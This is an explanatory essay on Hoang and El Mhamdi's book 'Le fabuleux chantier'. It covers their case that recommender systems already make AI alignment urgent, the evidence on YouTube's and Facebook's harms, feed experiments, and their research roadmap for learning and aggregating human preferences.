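# "Le fabuleux chantier", Hoang and El Mhamdi's roadmap for robustly beneficial AI

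## What is the book, and what does it argue?

*Le fabuleux chantier: rendre l'intelligence artificielle robustement bénéfique*, by Lê Nguyên Hoang and El Mahdi El Mhamdi, is a 296-page French book for general readers about making artificial intelligence (AI) beneficial. EDP Sciences published it in November 2019. The title translates roughly as "The fabulous endeavour: making artificial intelligence robustly beneficial", though a *chantier* is also a building site. Hoang and El Mhamdi's main example is the recommender system, an algorithm that chooses which videos, posts or products to show each user. They argue that because of these systems, making AI beneficial is already an urgent problem.

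Both men were then researchers at EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne. Hoang, a mathematician by training, ran the popular science YouTube channel Science4All and a second channel, ZettaBytes, about research at EPFL's school of computing. He had already written a book on Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability given new evidence. El Mhamdi had just finished a doctorate in EPFL's Distributed Computing Laboratory. According to EPFL's *In a new book, IC scientists draft a roadmap for beneficial AI*, he studied robustness in biological networks and in machine learning systems that run across many computers.

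Before the final edits, El Mhamdi and Hoang posted a chapter-by-chapter summary on the Effective Altruism Forum and asked for criticism. They hoped the book would reach people who were curious about AI but had no background in it, and technical readers who wanted an overview of AI safety. Hoang expected his YouTube viewers to be its core readers. The summary gives the argument in their own words, though the printed chapters may differ in detail.

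### The three theses

Hoang and El Mhamdi argue that making AIs beneficial is urgent (Thesis 1) and a huge challenge (Thesis 2). They conclude from this that talented people of every kind should get the best possible conditions for helping (Thesis 3), and they call this conclusion the real goal of the book.

The inference works because a problem that is both urgent and hard needs many people soon. If it were urgent but easy, a few engineers at the large platforms could fix it. If it were hard but distant, a small academic field could take its time.

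The conclusion also assumes that present efforts fall short and that more people would help. El Mhamdi and Hoang support the first assumption piecemeal, remarking in one chapter after another how little research exists on the subproblem at hand. A reader on the forum challenged the second. He or she thought that AI safety mostly needed academic researchers, and saw little use in making it a hot topic at corporations that do no AI research. El Mhamdi and Hoang replied that they wanted to encourage the ethical discussions under way in big technology companies, and that in chapter 7 they urge Google and Facebook to organise such discussions, for instance by sharing their ethical dilemmas and perhaps parts of their code. This is a reasonable answer for Google and Facebook, but they did not explain what a firm that does no AI research would contribute.

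The 17 chapters follow the theses closely. After an opening chapter, chapters 2 to 6 argue that making AI robustly beneficial is urgent. They cover the reach of today's algorithms, the harms of recommenders, the role of information in civilisation, the obstacles to slowing AI down, and the chance of human-level AI. Chapters 7 to 15 argue that the task is difficult. They first discuss competition between developers, the problem of control, machine learning and the choice of objectives, then lay out a roadmap of research problems from chapter 11. Chapter 16 proposes a "computational moral philosophy", and chapter 17 suggests what readers can do, from funding research to starting a discussion group.

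Computational moral philosophy combines moral philosophy with computer science. It is meant to fill a gap that El Mhamdi described to EPFL, where people often leave the ethical questions in AI to ethicists, who send them back as questions for computer science. Hoang and El Mhamdi want to restate such questions in computational terms. They propose using data in moral philosophy, and using complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory a computation needs, to put practical limits on moral theories. For example, a theory might require a video site to show each viewer whatever will do the most good for everyone in the long run. Even someone who accepts the theory cannot apply it if the calculation takes a year and the page has to load in a fraction of a second, so it is more useful to ask which approximation would be good enough.

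Hoang and El Mhamdi describe this predicament with a phrase from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, "philosophy with a deadline". Hoang thought the need was already urgent, since every day without an ethical framework exposed people to more hate speech, false news and the like. It is less clear who should do the philosophy. In *EPFL scientists call for ethical framework to govern algorithms* (2020), a notice from the university's EcoCloud research centre, Hoang and El Mhamdi appear to assign these questions to computer scientists. The forum summary also calls for psychologists, economists, jurists and legislators, which fits Thesis 3 better.

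### The basic concepts, with a video recommender

When someone opens a video site, an algorithm chooses what to show them. Engineers build the algorithm to maximise some measure of success, called the objective function. Suppose that measure is minutes watched.

Chapter 9 explains reinforcement learning, which El Mhamdi and Hoang expect the most influential AIs, present and future, to rely on, or on something similar. A reinforcement learning system starts from a *state*, takes an *action*, receives a *reward* and arrives in a new state. For the video site, the state is the site's record of the viewer, such as the videos she has watched and which one she just finished. The action is the next recommendation, and the reward is the number of minutes she then watches.

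The system learns to maximise all its future rewards together, with later ones counting for less. Write r₁, r₂, r₃ for the rewards that follow successive recommendations, and γ (gamma) for a discount factor between 0 and 1. The system then seeks the actions with the highest expected value of

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Suppose a recommendation algorithm with discount factor γ must choose between two videos. One would keep a viewer watching for ten minutes, after which she would leave. The other would keep her for six minutes and lead her to two more videos of six minutes each. With γ = 0.9, the run of three videos is worth 6 + 5.4 + 4.86 = 16.26, which is more than 10, so the algorithm recommends the first of the three. With γ = 0.3, the same run is worth only 8.34, so it recommends the ten-minute video. The closer γ is to 1, the more the algorithm favours whatever keeps people on the site, without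 any engineer having to program that preference explicitly.

At the start, the system has none of these numbers. It estimates them by trying recommendations and recording the results, so it has to divide its choices between exploitation (videos that have done well before) and exploration (videos with little record). Exploration can itself do harm, because the system has to show a teenager a video about extreme dieting to find out how she reacts to it. "Le fabuleux chantier" discusses this problem as unsafe exploration.

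Alignment means making an algorithm's objective match what people want from it. For much of the evening, minutes watched is a fair proxy for what a viewer wants, since people seldom sit through videos they dislike, but it stops being one once she would rather have gone to bed. El Mhamdi and Hoang call alignment "nearly a necessary and sufficient condition" for making powerful AIs robustly beneficial. That is a strong claim if alignment covers only the choice of objective, because a system with a well-chosen objective can still go wrong on false data or a hacked computer. The claim is more plausible if alignment covers everything that feeds into the reward, including the data and the machines, and the roadmap chapters address both.

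"Robustly" means that the AI must also stay beneficial despite bugs, bad data, attacks, unforeseen side effects and moral uncertainty. A recommender might serve its viewers well on an ordinary day but fail when thousands of fake accounts promote a false cure. It might also work exactly as its designers intended and still do harm because they were wrong about what is good for people. On the Robustly Beneficial Wiki, which they edited with colleagues, Hoang and El Mhamdi conclude that algorithms must be able to reason about their own ignorance, including moral ignorance.

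The wording of the theses matters because, in chapter 7, Hoang and El Mhamdi distinguish making beneficial AIs from making AIs beneficial, which they think is much harder. A careful team might build one good recommender from scratch, but that would do little for YouTube's viewers, because YouTube's recommender belongs to a company with its own incentives and rivals.

### The title that the authors gave up

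The book's working title was "AI kills – The fabulous enterprise to make it robustly beneficial". Its first two words summed up the claim in chapter 3 that recommenders had already contributed to deaths as a side effect of maximising attention. El Mhamdi and Hoang admitted designing those words as clickbait. They expected many people to misuse the title but were confident they could justify it to a calm person in three minutes. They also planned to print the subtitle in a particularly large font, and thought the example of YouTube would lead readers away from the Terminator cliché.

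Other effective altruists had questioned the title before the post, and the forum's readers then criticised it too. One of them argued that a book for the general public could shape the discussion in many unintended ways. This commenter conceded that a more sober title would probably attract fewer readers, but said that those readers would be better informed and the debate would be less likely to become confused and politicised.

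Hoang and El Mhamdi first defended their choice on grounds of scale. They agreed that targeted discussions were better, but said these might not reach enough people given how urgent the problem was, and that some academics might respond well to a public debate. Hoang had given many public talks and had found it easy to raise the book's concerns with all sorts of audiences, although he greatly feared what the media might do. He and El Mhamdi also pointed to a section in chapter 1 that apologised for the title, and to their appeals for calm throughout the text, but conceded that such passages could only influence people who read the book.

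That concession is hard to dismiss, because many more people see a title than read a first chapter. In their post, Hoang and El Mhamdi had reported a worry that the book itself might not be "sufficiently robustly beneficial", and by that standard "AI kills" was a poor title. It needed a calm listener with three minutes to spare, and they were expecting abuse. When another reader remained unconvinced, Hoang and El Mhamdi replied that the critics had persuaded them, and they dropped "AI kills" from the title.

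One reader warned that describing an AI race as inevitable in a book for the public might help fuel it. Another said the summary didn't mention the good that AI already does, and thought the authors personified AI too much, arguing that it is only a function that makes predictions from input variables. Hoang and El Mhamdi replied that chapter 5 discusses the opportunities at length. They agreed that they should probably add something about the side effects of personification, but said it is a very useful way to anticipate what reinforcement learning systems will do. Hoang continued to use personification in the technical version of the roadmap, where the five steps are characters called Alice, Bob, Charlie, Dave and Erin.

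### The roadmap paper, the group and the English edition

That technical version is a paper by Hoang, which the Robustly Beneficial Wiki calls the ABCDE roadmap, after the characters' initials. It divides alignment into collecting data, modelling the world, judging what is desirable, designing incentives, and acting. Hoang revised the paper around the time of the book, and his reasons for urgency changed between versions.

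In the version of his paper that predates the book, Hoang presents alignment as critical above all in the long run. He still wants work to start at once, because human-level AI might arrive within a decade. He argues that even a 1% chance of that is far greater than the chance of a collision with a large asteroid. The February 2020 version opens instead by arguing that recommender systems already make alignment urgent. Its conclusion also refers to the "robust alignment" of "algorithms" rather than to aligning "AIs", as the earlier version did.

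The book falls between the two versions of the argument. It has a chapter on human-level AI, but El Mhamdi and Hoang say explicitly that Thesis 1 does not need it, to avoid a quarrel with sceptics. By early 2020 the emphasis had settled on current systems. In *The fabulous endeavor*, a talk under the book's English title, Hoang (2020) argued for urgency from today's most powerful AIs, with YouTube's recommender as the example, and then sketched the roadmap. The change makes the argument easier to check, since researchers can study a recommender that is already running, but it also makes the argument depend much more on what they find.

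Hoang's earlier paper also has a section on work outside AI research: making the subject respectable, improving the quality of debate, raising funds and recruiting, and training newcomers. Thesis 3 of the book reads like an expansion of that section. Hoang and El Mhamdi could act on it through a small organisation, the Robustly Beneficial group, which met regularly at EPFL and was open to anyone who asked to join. The group had a podcast and a series of talks, and its members wrote most of the wiki, with Hoang, El Mhamdi and Louis Faucon as the main authors. The wiki covers why AI ethics matters, how AI works, why the problem is hard and how people might solve it, in roughly the same order as the book. It also lists pages for 15 kinds of contributor, including physicists, journalists and medical doctors. Most of its pages were unfinished at launch.

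EPFL announced an English edition for 2020, and in February 2020 EPFL EcoCloud still expected it within months. A later profile in Polytechnique Insights, *El Mahdi El Mhamdi*, calls it "upcoming" under a new title, *The Fabulous Endeavor: Robustly Beneficial Information*. By then El Mhamdi was an assistant professor at École Polytechnique and a research scientist at Google, which owns YouTube. The English edition does not appear to have come out, and the French book seems to have received no written reviews in the French-language press.

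A Swiss broadcast covered the book on 27 April 2020. The description in Avis d'experts' *How to make artificial intelligence work for you* (2020) lists the future arrival of "superintelligence" as a major concern for Hoang and El Mhamdi. But El Mhamdi had told EPFL that nobody needs to imagine far-fetched AI to see why safety is urgent.

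## Why did the authors think the problem could not wait?

The main case for urgency is in chapters 2 and 3 of the book. Recommenders reach billions of people, and companies build them to hold attention. Content that holds attention is sometimes false or hateful, so a recommender that works as designed can misinform people or set them against each other. El Mhamdi and Hoang conclude that, with so many viewers, some people have already died as a result.

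### The reach of YouTube's recommender

El Mhamdi and Hoang write that YouTube's 2 billion users watch over 1 billion hours of video a day, or about half an hour each. They attribute 70% of views to the site's recommender. They think this system and Facebook's are probably the most powerful AIs of their time.

The billion hours come from YouTube's *You know what’s cool?* (2017), a post celebrating a milestone the site had passed the year before. The 70% comes from Neal Mohan, then YouTube's chief product officer. He said at the CES trade show in January 2018 that recommendations drive more than 70% of the time people spend watching, according to CNET's *YouTube's AI is the puppet master over most of what you watch* (2018). CNET corrected the number a few hours after publishing, and CBS News' *CES* (2018) still has what seems to be the earlier version, 75%. Tubefilter's *YouTube Says 70% Of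 All Watch Time Is Driven By Its Own* (2018) also gives the figure as a share of watch time.

El Mhamdi and Hoang described this as a share of views. EPFL then described it as a share of videos watched, and its EcoCloud centre, in a second notice, described it as a share of "viewing decisions". These are different quantities. Suppose a viewer watches five 14-minute videos that were recommended to her and five 6-minute videos that she searched for. Recommendations account for 70 of her 100 minutes but only half of her views.

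The slip barely weakens the argument, since time is probably the better measure of influence. Seventy per cent of a billion hours a day is 700 million hours, the figure a former YouTube engineer gives in WIRED's *The Toxic Potential of YouTube’s Feedback Loop*. A bigger problem is that neither measure shows what people would have watched without the recommender. They might have found many of the same videos through searches or subscriptions.

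Scale also makes rare mistakes common. *A Roadmap for End-to-End Robust Alignment* (Hoang, 2020) gives the example of an algorithm that is right 99.9999% of the time. A recommender with that accuracy would still make thousands of errors a day if it made billions of decisions. In chapter 4 of the book, Hoang and El Mhamdi add a historical reason to care about such errors. They count language, writing and printing among the greatest breakthroughs in history, because each gave people more command of information, and they expect AI to upset societies in a similar way.

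The claim that recommenders maximise attention was close to YouTube's own account. Some years earlier, the company had decided to judge videos by minutes watched instead of clicks, because it thought time was a better sign of enjoyment. The engineer who wrote in WIRED worked on the recommender in 2010 and 2011, and one of his main tasks was to make people stay longer. Mohan told his audience at CES that the average mobile session lasted over an hour "because of what our recommendations engines are putting in front of you". El Mhamdi told EPFL that people worry about a runaway AI that nobody can switch off, yet millions already cannot switch off their phones because apps have learned to keep them attached. "Maximises attention" is a simplification, since YouTube later said that not all watch time is equal.

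Chapter 3 lists the side effects that El Mhamdi and Hoang blame on this objective, including lost privacy, bias, addiction, mental disorders, junk news, polarisation and "pandemics of anger". The chapter's most serious claim is that AI already kills, which was the basis for a book title they later abandoned. They base this claim on two cases, the spread of anti-vaccination views and the persecution of the Rohingya in Myanmar.

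### Vaccine refusal

To cause a death through vaccine refusal, a recommender has to show someone a misleading video that she would not otherwise have seen. The video has to change her mind, she or her child has to go unvaccinated, and someone has to catch the disease and die.

Some invented numbers show why the authors could be confident anyway. Suppose that a recommender shows such videos to 100 million extra people, that one in 10,000 of them refuses a vaccine because of it, and that one refusal in 1,000 leads to a death. Then

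100,000,000 × 1/10,000 × 1/1,000 = 10 deaths.

A survey would probably miss an effect on one viewer in 10,000, even though ten people die in this example. The calculation also shows how little the authors could know about the size of the harm, because the result is proportional to a persuasion rate that nobody has measured. If the rate is a hundred times higher, 1,000 people die. The recommender also shows people videos by doctors, and if those persuade enough viewers to vaccinate, it may prevent more deaths than it causes.

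Research on the first link doesn't establish the later ones. *"Down the Rabbit Hole" of Vaccine Misinformation on YouTube*, a 2021 network study, concerns exposure to misinformation, and measuring exposure doesn't show how many people refused vaccines or died as a result. Hoang's paper is more cautious on this point than the book's summary. He writes that YouTube's recommender "might" suggest billions of anti-vaccine videos and so bring back deadly diseases.

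YouTube had also begun to act before the book came out. In January 2019 it announced that it would recommend fewer "borderline" videos, such as those promoting a phony miracle cure for a serious illness. YouTube later said that US watch time from recommendations of such videos, on channels the viewer did not subscribe to, had fallen by 70% that year. YouTube both defined the category and measured the drop. If the figure is roughly right, the recommender had been responsible for a good deal of that viewing, and YouTube could reduce it within months once it chose to.

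### The Rohingya in Myanmar

In August 2017 Myanmar's security forces began a campaign of killing, rape and arson against the Rohingya, a Muslim minority in the west of the country. According to UN Geneva's *Human Rights Council holds interactive dialogue* (2018), the chair of a UN fact-finding mission reported that at least 10,000 people had died and three-quarters of a million had fled to Bangladesh.

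The mission called the role of social media "significant", but it also said, as Euronews (2018) reported, that the extent to which Facebook posts had led to real-world violence still needed independent and thorough examination. It also did not examine the recommender. Chris Sidoti, one of its members, told Amnesty International's researchers for *The Social Atrocity* (2022) that the mission had no information about how Facebook's algorithms worked. The UN finding available when the book appeared was therefore about people using Facebook to spread hatred, and the mission could not separate the algorithm's role from theirs.

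Some of those people were soldiers. Koumjian announced in *Reports on Myanmar Military's Anti-Rohingya hate Speech Campaign and Myanmar Authorities' Failure* (2024) that the army had run a covert Facebook network to spread hate speech at the time of the attacks. Koumjian heads a second UN body, which prepares evidence for prosecutions. According to The Jakarta Post's *Myanmar army behind Facebook pages spewing hate speech* (2024), his investigators analysed 43 Facebook pages from July to December 2017 and called the campaign "systematic and coordinated".

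Amnesty could draw on evidence that came out after the book, including internal Facebook documents that the whistle-blower Frances Haugen disclosed in 2021. It makes a good case that the algorithms amplified hatred, although the measurements come from other years or other countries:

- According to one of Haugen's documents, Facebook staff found in 2020 that over 70% of the views of one video by U Wirathu, a leading anti-Rohingya monk, came from the feature that automatically plays a suggested video after the last one ends.
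- Internal Facebook research from 2016, which the Wall Street Journal reported in 2020, looked at large political groups in Germany. It attributed 64% of all joins to extremist groups to Facebook's own recommendation tools.
- After riots in 2014, Facebook gave users in Myanmar stickers with peaceful messages to post on hateful content. Activists involved in the campaign said that the algorithm counted the stickers as engagement and showed the posts to more people, a small case of Goodhart's law.

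Amnesty relies on witnesses for 2017 itself. An aid worker recalled that Facebook showed the comments with the most reactions first, so people saw the vilest ones most.

Nobody has measured whether this amplification caused deaths. Amnesty argues that it did, because years of dehumanising posts built support for the army's campaign. It quotes Victoire Rio, a digital rights researcher who worked in Myanmar. She found it hard to tie the events of 2017 to individual posts but had no doubt that the campaigns on Facebook helped to create an "enabling environment". Amnesty also cites a study of the Rwandan genocide, which found 65–77% more killings in villages that could receive a hate radio station than in villages that could not. The study is strong evidence that propaganda can kill but weaker evidence about algorithms, since the radio station didn't use them and Amnesty offers no similar comparison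 for Facebook in Myanmar.

The closest link between Facebook and a death comes from before the genocide. In July 2014, a viral Facebook post falsely blamed two Muslim men for a rape in Mandalay. Lethal riots followed, and the authorities temporarily blocked Facebook. It is unknown how many people saw the post because of the ranking algorithm and how many saw it because friends shared it.

"AI kills" is probably true in the weak sense that some people would still be alive if recommenders had worked differently. The authors had much less evidence about how many, and in Myanmar most of the blame belongs to the army, which had its own plans and propagandists.

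### What experiments on feeds have found

The middle of the chain, whether changing a feed changes what people think and feel, is easier to study. Researchers have run several large experiments on this since 2019, and the results give mixed support to Hoang and El Mhamdi's argument.

The least favourable result concerns YouTube, their main example. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, built a copy of the site and recruited 8,883 Americans for four experiments. In the first three, people watched a video about gun control or the minimum wage and then chose up to four more. After each video, some saw two recommendations from each side, while others saw three that agreed with the video they had just watched and one that did not.

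The slanted recommendations changed what people watched. Among conservatives, for instance, they cut the share of liberal videos people chose by 12 percentage points. But people's opinions hardly changed. Only two comparisons showed a significant effect, of 0.03 and 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the fourth experiment, the researchers played people a fixed sequence of videos, and sequences that grew more extreme had no more effect than sequences that stayed at the same level.

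These results are hard to reconcile with the popular story that YouTube radicalises large numbers of its users, but we can learn less from them about the book's own cases. The average session lasted 23 minutes, so the experiments could not detect any effects of months of viewing. They could also have missed effects on a small group of susceptible people. Liu and colleagues avoided topics such as vaccine scepticism and white nationalism on ethical grounds. That was surely right, but it means the experiments leave out the subjects that El Mhamdi and Hoang link to deaths.

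Hostile content seems to affect people's feelings. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) tested this on X (formerly Twitter) before the 2024 US election, in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, which *Science* published in 2025. They had 1,256 people install a browser extension that could reorder their feeds. A language model scored each political post for eight attitudes, such as animosity towards the other party or support for undemocratic practices, and flagged posts that expressed at least four. The extension left feeds unchanged for three days. For the next week, it moved flagged posts down for some users and added more of them for others.

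Users who saw fewer hostile posts rated the other party 2.11 degrees warmer on a 100-degree scale than their control group did (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06). Users who saw more of them rated it 2.48 degrees colder (0.17 to 4.79). The researchers estimate that each shift equals about three years of the recent change in American attitudes. Both intervals come close to zero, though, and the study did not test whether the effect lasted. Users also reported less anger and sadness while scrolling a calmer feed, but the final survey found no clear difference in these emotions.

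Piccardi and colleagues found that political posts attracted more engagement than other posts, but that hostile political posts did not attract more than moderate ones. This is awkward for the authors' explanation that recommenders spread hostility because it holds attention. Feeds designed to hold attention may instead promote political posts in general, and spread hostility as a result.

Neither experiment compared a real recommender with no recommender. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) made that comparison by randomly assigning 4,965 American users to X's algorithmic feed or to a chronological feed of only the accounts they followed, for seven weeks in 2023. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching the algorithm on moved opinions on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction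 (0.04 to 0.21). On a bell curve, that would move someone from the middle to about the 55th percentile. Hostility between the parties did not change.

Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. Gauthier and colleagues trace part of the difference to the accounts people follow. The algorithm leads users to follow conservative activists, and they keep following those accounts after switching it off.

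This is the best evidence so far for urgency, though it concerns a different platform and a shift in opinion that many people would not call harmful. If a recommender's influence outlasts the recommender, repairing the system later will not undo that influence. The experiment may also explain why earlier studies of Facebook and Instagram, which switched the algorithm off for existing users, found no political effect.

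### A 1% chance of human-level AI

Chapter 6 moves from present harms to possible ones. El Mhamdi and Hoang argue that people should have assigned a probability of at least 1% to human-level AI by 2025. They based this estimate on surveys of experts, the past record of expert predictions and theoretical considerations, and called the estimate very conservative. They thought even 1% was enough to be extremely worried, because the side effects of such a system would be far larger than a recommender's.

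By the end of 2025 there was no general agreement that human-level AI had arrived, but this cannot refute the 1% estimate, which already implied that it probably would not arrive by then. A sceptic who put the chance at one in 10,000 would have given this outcome a probability of 0.9999 rather than 0.99, so by Bayes' theorem the outcome favours the sceptic by a factor of only 1.01. If 1% forecasts were accurate, it would take about 300 independent ones before the chance that none of the events happened fell below 5%.

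A better test of the 1% figure is how far AI has come since 2019. In late 2026 the best systems prove famous conjectures and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Such fast progress makes 1% look cautious in hindsight, but it doesn't show that 1% was the right figure in 2019.

### Why not slow down?

Chapter 5 argues against trying to slow AI development, though slowing it is an obvious response if AI is dangerous and nobody knows how to make it safe. Hoang and El Mhamdi thought that companies and governments had too much to gain from AI for anyone to slow it greatly. They also thought that many people would feel a moral duty to press on, given what AI could do for healthcare, energy and research. They said effort would be better spent on making the most influential AIs beneficial.

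According to Chapter 7, developers are racing, so nobody can impose very demanding constraints on them. Hoang explains in his roadmap paper that a safety measure is useful only if it covers all of the most powerful algorithms, and developers may not adopt one that reduces performance too much. He applies this reasoning to proposals that would limit how a system can learn in return for provable guarantees.

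The experiments on X give a rough idea of how much engagement a company would lose by adopting such measures. People who were given the algorithmic feed became more engaged, by 0.14 standard deviations, so a company would be reluctant to remove it. Pushing hostile posts down had no statistically significant effect on time spent, likes or reposts, which makes it a much better candidate by Hoang's test. But even if a measure loses a company little engagement, the company still needs some reason to adopt it.

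How much a company loses by adopting a safety measure also depends on whether its competitors must adopt it too. Suppose two video sites would each lose 5% of their viewers to the other if they alone adopted a stricter recommender. If a law required both to adopt it, those viewers would have no less strict rival to move to, and most of the loss would disappear. Hoang and El Mhamdi treat the race as a fixed limit on what safety researchers can ask for, but common rules could change that limit.

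The book's own theses can support a case for slowing down. If alignment is urgent and very hard, researchers need time above all, and a slower pace would give them more. Slowing down would mostly delay AI's benefits, whereas some of the harms it could prevent would be permanent. It also need not mean halting research everywhere. In mid-2014, Facebook had one Burmese-speaking moderator for Myanmar, according to Amnesty International, though Facebook was the internet for most users there. A rule that a platform may grow only as fast as it hires people who can read the local language would have slowed Facebook's growth in Myanmar.

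There are good objections to slowing AI progress. Delaying a medicine by five years also causes deaths, and a country that slows down alone may lose influence over how others build AI. Slower progress would leave YouTube's existing recommender running unchanged, which matters a great deal if today's harms are the main reason for urgency.

Hoang and El Mhamdi considered the question open. They told a reader on the forum that the argument that fighting AI progress is morally wrong was compelling, but that the opposite argument was "equally compelling" for anyone concerned about powerful AIs. In chapter 6 they try to raise that concern, so any reader they persuade has reason to doubt chapter 5.

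## How would the roadmap work out what people want?

If a recommender should not maximise attention, someone has to decide what it should maximise instead, and chapters 11 to 13 of the book discuss how. Hoang's roadmap paper divides the work among his five characters, three of whom work out what people want. Erin collects data about the world, Dave infers from the data what the world is probably like, and Charlie scores how desirable each possible state of the world is. Bob then turns those scores into rewards for Alice, a reinforcement learning system. Hoang calls Alice "the real danger" because only she acts on the world, but she will pursue whatever goal the others give her.

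### Data and the state of the world

A video site has plenty of data, but much of it is about clicks and some is fraudulent. Hoang wants Erin to look for better sources, such as satellite images, from which software can estimate poverty and farm yields. She also needs to know where her data comes from. An electronic signature lets anyone check that a file came from the holder of a secret key and that nobody has altered it since. Hoang thinks signatures may eventually be crucial for telling reliable recordings from deepfakes. He also suggests storing critical records across many computers, using the kind of agreement protocol found in blockchains, so that people can trace a record's history. Neither tool shows that a statement is true, because people can also sign videos that give false medical advice.

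Erin's work also threatens privacy. Hoang mentions differential privacy, which adds enough random noise to statistics that they reveal very little about any one person, and homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. The noise obscures small groups more than large ones, which is a problem here because the people most at risk from a recommender may be a small minority.

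Dave then has to interpret the data, some of which people may have faked to mislead him. He uses Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a theory T after seeing data D:

P(T|D) = P(D|T) × P(T) / P(D)

Suppose a health video gets 50,000 likes overnight. Either viewers love it or someone has bought fake accounts. Dave starts with a 10% probability of fraud, and he thinks such a surge has a 60% chance of happening if there is fraud and a 5% chance if there is not. The probability of fraud is now

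0.6 × 0.1 / (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.9) = 57%.

If Dave kept only the likelier theory, he would report the video as a fraud and have a 43% chance of being wrong. Hoang wants him to pass on both theories with their probabilities, so the system can, for example, wait for more evidence before promoting the video. When there are too many theories to list, Dave can work with a sample of plausible ones.

The answer depends heavily on the numbers Dave starts with. If honest videos have a 20% chance of such a surge instead of 5%, the probability of fraud falls to 25%. People would want to check assumptions like these, but Hoang warns that Dave's report might be billions of pages long and that making it readable might take too many resources.

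### Learning from comparisons

Charlie's job is the hardest of the three. Hoang thinks looking for an ideal account of what people want is probably hopeless, and asks only for scores that are "good enough" to avoid catastrophes such as severe misinformation or major discrimination.

One way to get such scores is to ask people to compare two options at a time. The Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians have used since the 1950s, assumes that a person has a hidden score θ for each option. She chooses option i over option j with probability

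1 / (1 + exp(−(θi − θj))).

If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%. A gap of 1 gives about 73% and a gap of 2 about 88%, so the model allows for people who sometimes contradict themselves. An algorithm learns the scores by finding the values that make the person's actual choices most likely. If she picks a lecture over a prank video 73 times out of 100, the best estimate is that the lecture scores one point higher. Only the gaps matter, because adding ten points to every score would not change the probabilities.

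Nobody can compare billions of videos, so Hoang suggests describing each video by a list of features and learning how much each person values each feature. The algorithm can then score videos that person has never seen. He also considers inverse reinforcement learning, which infers people's goals from their behaviour. This doesn't require asking them questions, but on a video site the algorithm could easily learn that people want whatever holds their attention, which is the mistake the roadmap is meant to correct.

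The comparison model has since become a standard tool for training chatbots. People choose the better of two answers, and developers adjust the chatbot to fit those choices. Bareilles, Fageot and colleagues, including Hoang and El Mhamdi, studied a failure of this method in *On Monotonicity in AI Alignment* (2025). Training a language model on the judgement that answer y beats answer z can make the model less likely to produce y. In experiments with six Llama models, the score of the preferred answer sometimes fell and the score of the rejected answer sometimes rose.

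Bareilles and colleagues also proved that, under mild assumptions, giving a comparison slightly more weight never narrows the gap between the two answers. Both results can hold at once. If y falls from 2 to 1.5 while z falls from 1 to 0.2, the gap grows from 1 to 1.3.

In *Generalizing while preserving monotonicity in comparison-based preference learning models*, Fageot, Blanchard and colleagues (2025) report that the only models previously proved to raise the preferred option's score and lower the other's could not score options that nobody had compared. They found a class of models that can do both, but only if the features meet certain conditions. These conditions are worth checking for Hoang's idea of learning from features, because without them a volunteer who recommends a video could lower its score.

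### Combining people's scores

People disagree, so Charlie needs a rule for merging their scores. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved a limit on rules for merging rankings of three or more options. If such a rule always respects unanimous preferences, and ranks each pair of options only by how people rank that pair, then one person's ranking must always win. Hoang concludes that we should not demand too much of the rule.

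Hoang and El Mhamdi are interested in majority judgment, which gives each option the median of its scores. If five people score a moderation policy 2, 3, 6, 8 and 9, the group's score is 6. The person who gave 2 cannot lower that score by switching to 0, whereas the average would fall from 5.6 to 5.2.

The median also ignores how strongly people object. Suppose one policy gets scores of 0, 0, 6, 6 and 6, and another gets five 5s. Majority judgment picks the first, although two of the five people find it intolerable. This is a serious weakness in a book that takes the persecution of a minority in Myanmar as one of its main cases. Hoang's version of the rule can use a point other than the median, which would help, though someone would have to choose that point. If the rule used the score a quarter of the way up from the bottom, the first policy would get 0 and the second would win.

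Another difficulty is that John's 5 may not mean the same as Jane's 5. In the standard theory of utility, doubling all of Jane's scores doesn't change the preferences they describe, but it can change the median. Hoang says more work is needed on putting different people's scores on a common scale.

Even with a good rule, people cannot vote directly on an algorithm, because it has too many possible versions. A moderation system with d settings that are each on or off has 2^d versions. Thirty settings give over a billion, and a neural network that evaluates videos can have millions of settings. In "virtual democracy", each person instead compares a manageable number of cases. The system uses her answers to train a model of her preferences and counts the model's predictions as her votes on new cases. Hoang cites applications to driverless cars, kidney donation and food donation. In the food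 donation project, participants could interact with their own models and see how the system combined them, which helped them trust it.

The book discusses these problems through the Moral Machine, an online experiment by researchers at MIT. It asked visitors whom a driverless car should spare in an unavoidable accident, and collected about 40 million decisions from people in 233 countries and territories. El Mhamdi and Hoang thought it was a promising start, but objected that the voters were not representative of the population, that the experiment covered only a very narrow kind of dilemma, and that real systems have limited computing power.

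The last of these may be the easiest to fix. A recommender with a tenth of a second to poll a million models one after another would have only a ten-millionth of a second for each. It could instead poll a random thousand, whose median would usually fall between the 47th and 53rd percentiles of the full million. Random sampling wouldn't correct biased demographics, because the sample would reproduce whatever bias the million already have.

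### From preferences to volitions

In chapter 13, El Mhamdi and Hoang argue that AI should not simply follow the preferences people declare, because cognitive biases and inconsistencies distort them. Hoang gives the example of someone who prefers cat videos but would prefer to prefer mathematics videos. Her taste for cat videos is a preference, or what she wants now, while her wish to prefer mathematics videos is a volition, or what she would want to want after more information and thought.

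Hoang and El Mhamdi take this idea from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), he imagines that Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving Fred box A grants his request but does not help him. Yudkowsky proposed that a superintelligent AI should act on what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and only where those wishes agree.

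El Mhamdi and Hoang argue for this proposal in the book, and describe the Moral Machine as a primitive form of it. Hoang's paper changes it by having Charlie hold a virtual democracy among our better selves. Yudkowsky did not want a simple majority vote. He thought a strong, clear wish of 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, confused one of 60%, whereas under majority judgment the 60% would prevail.

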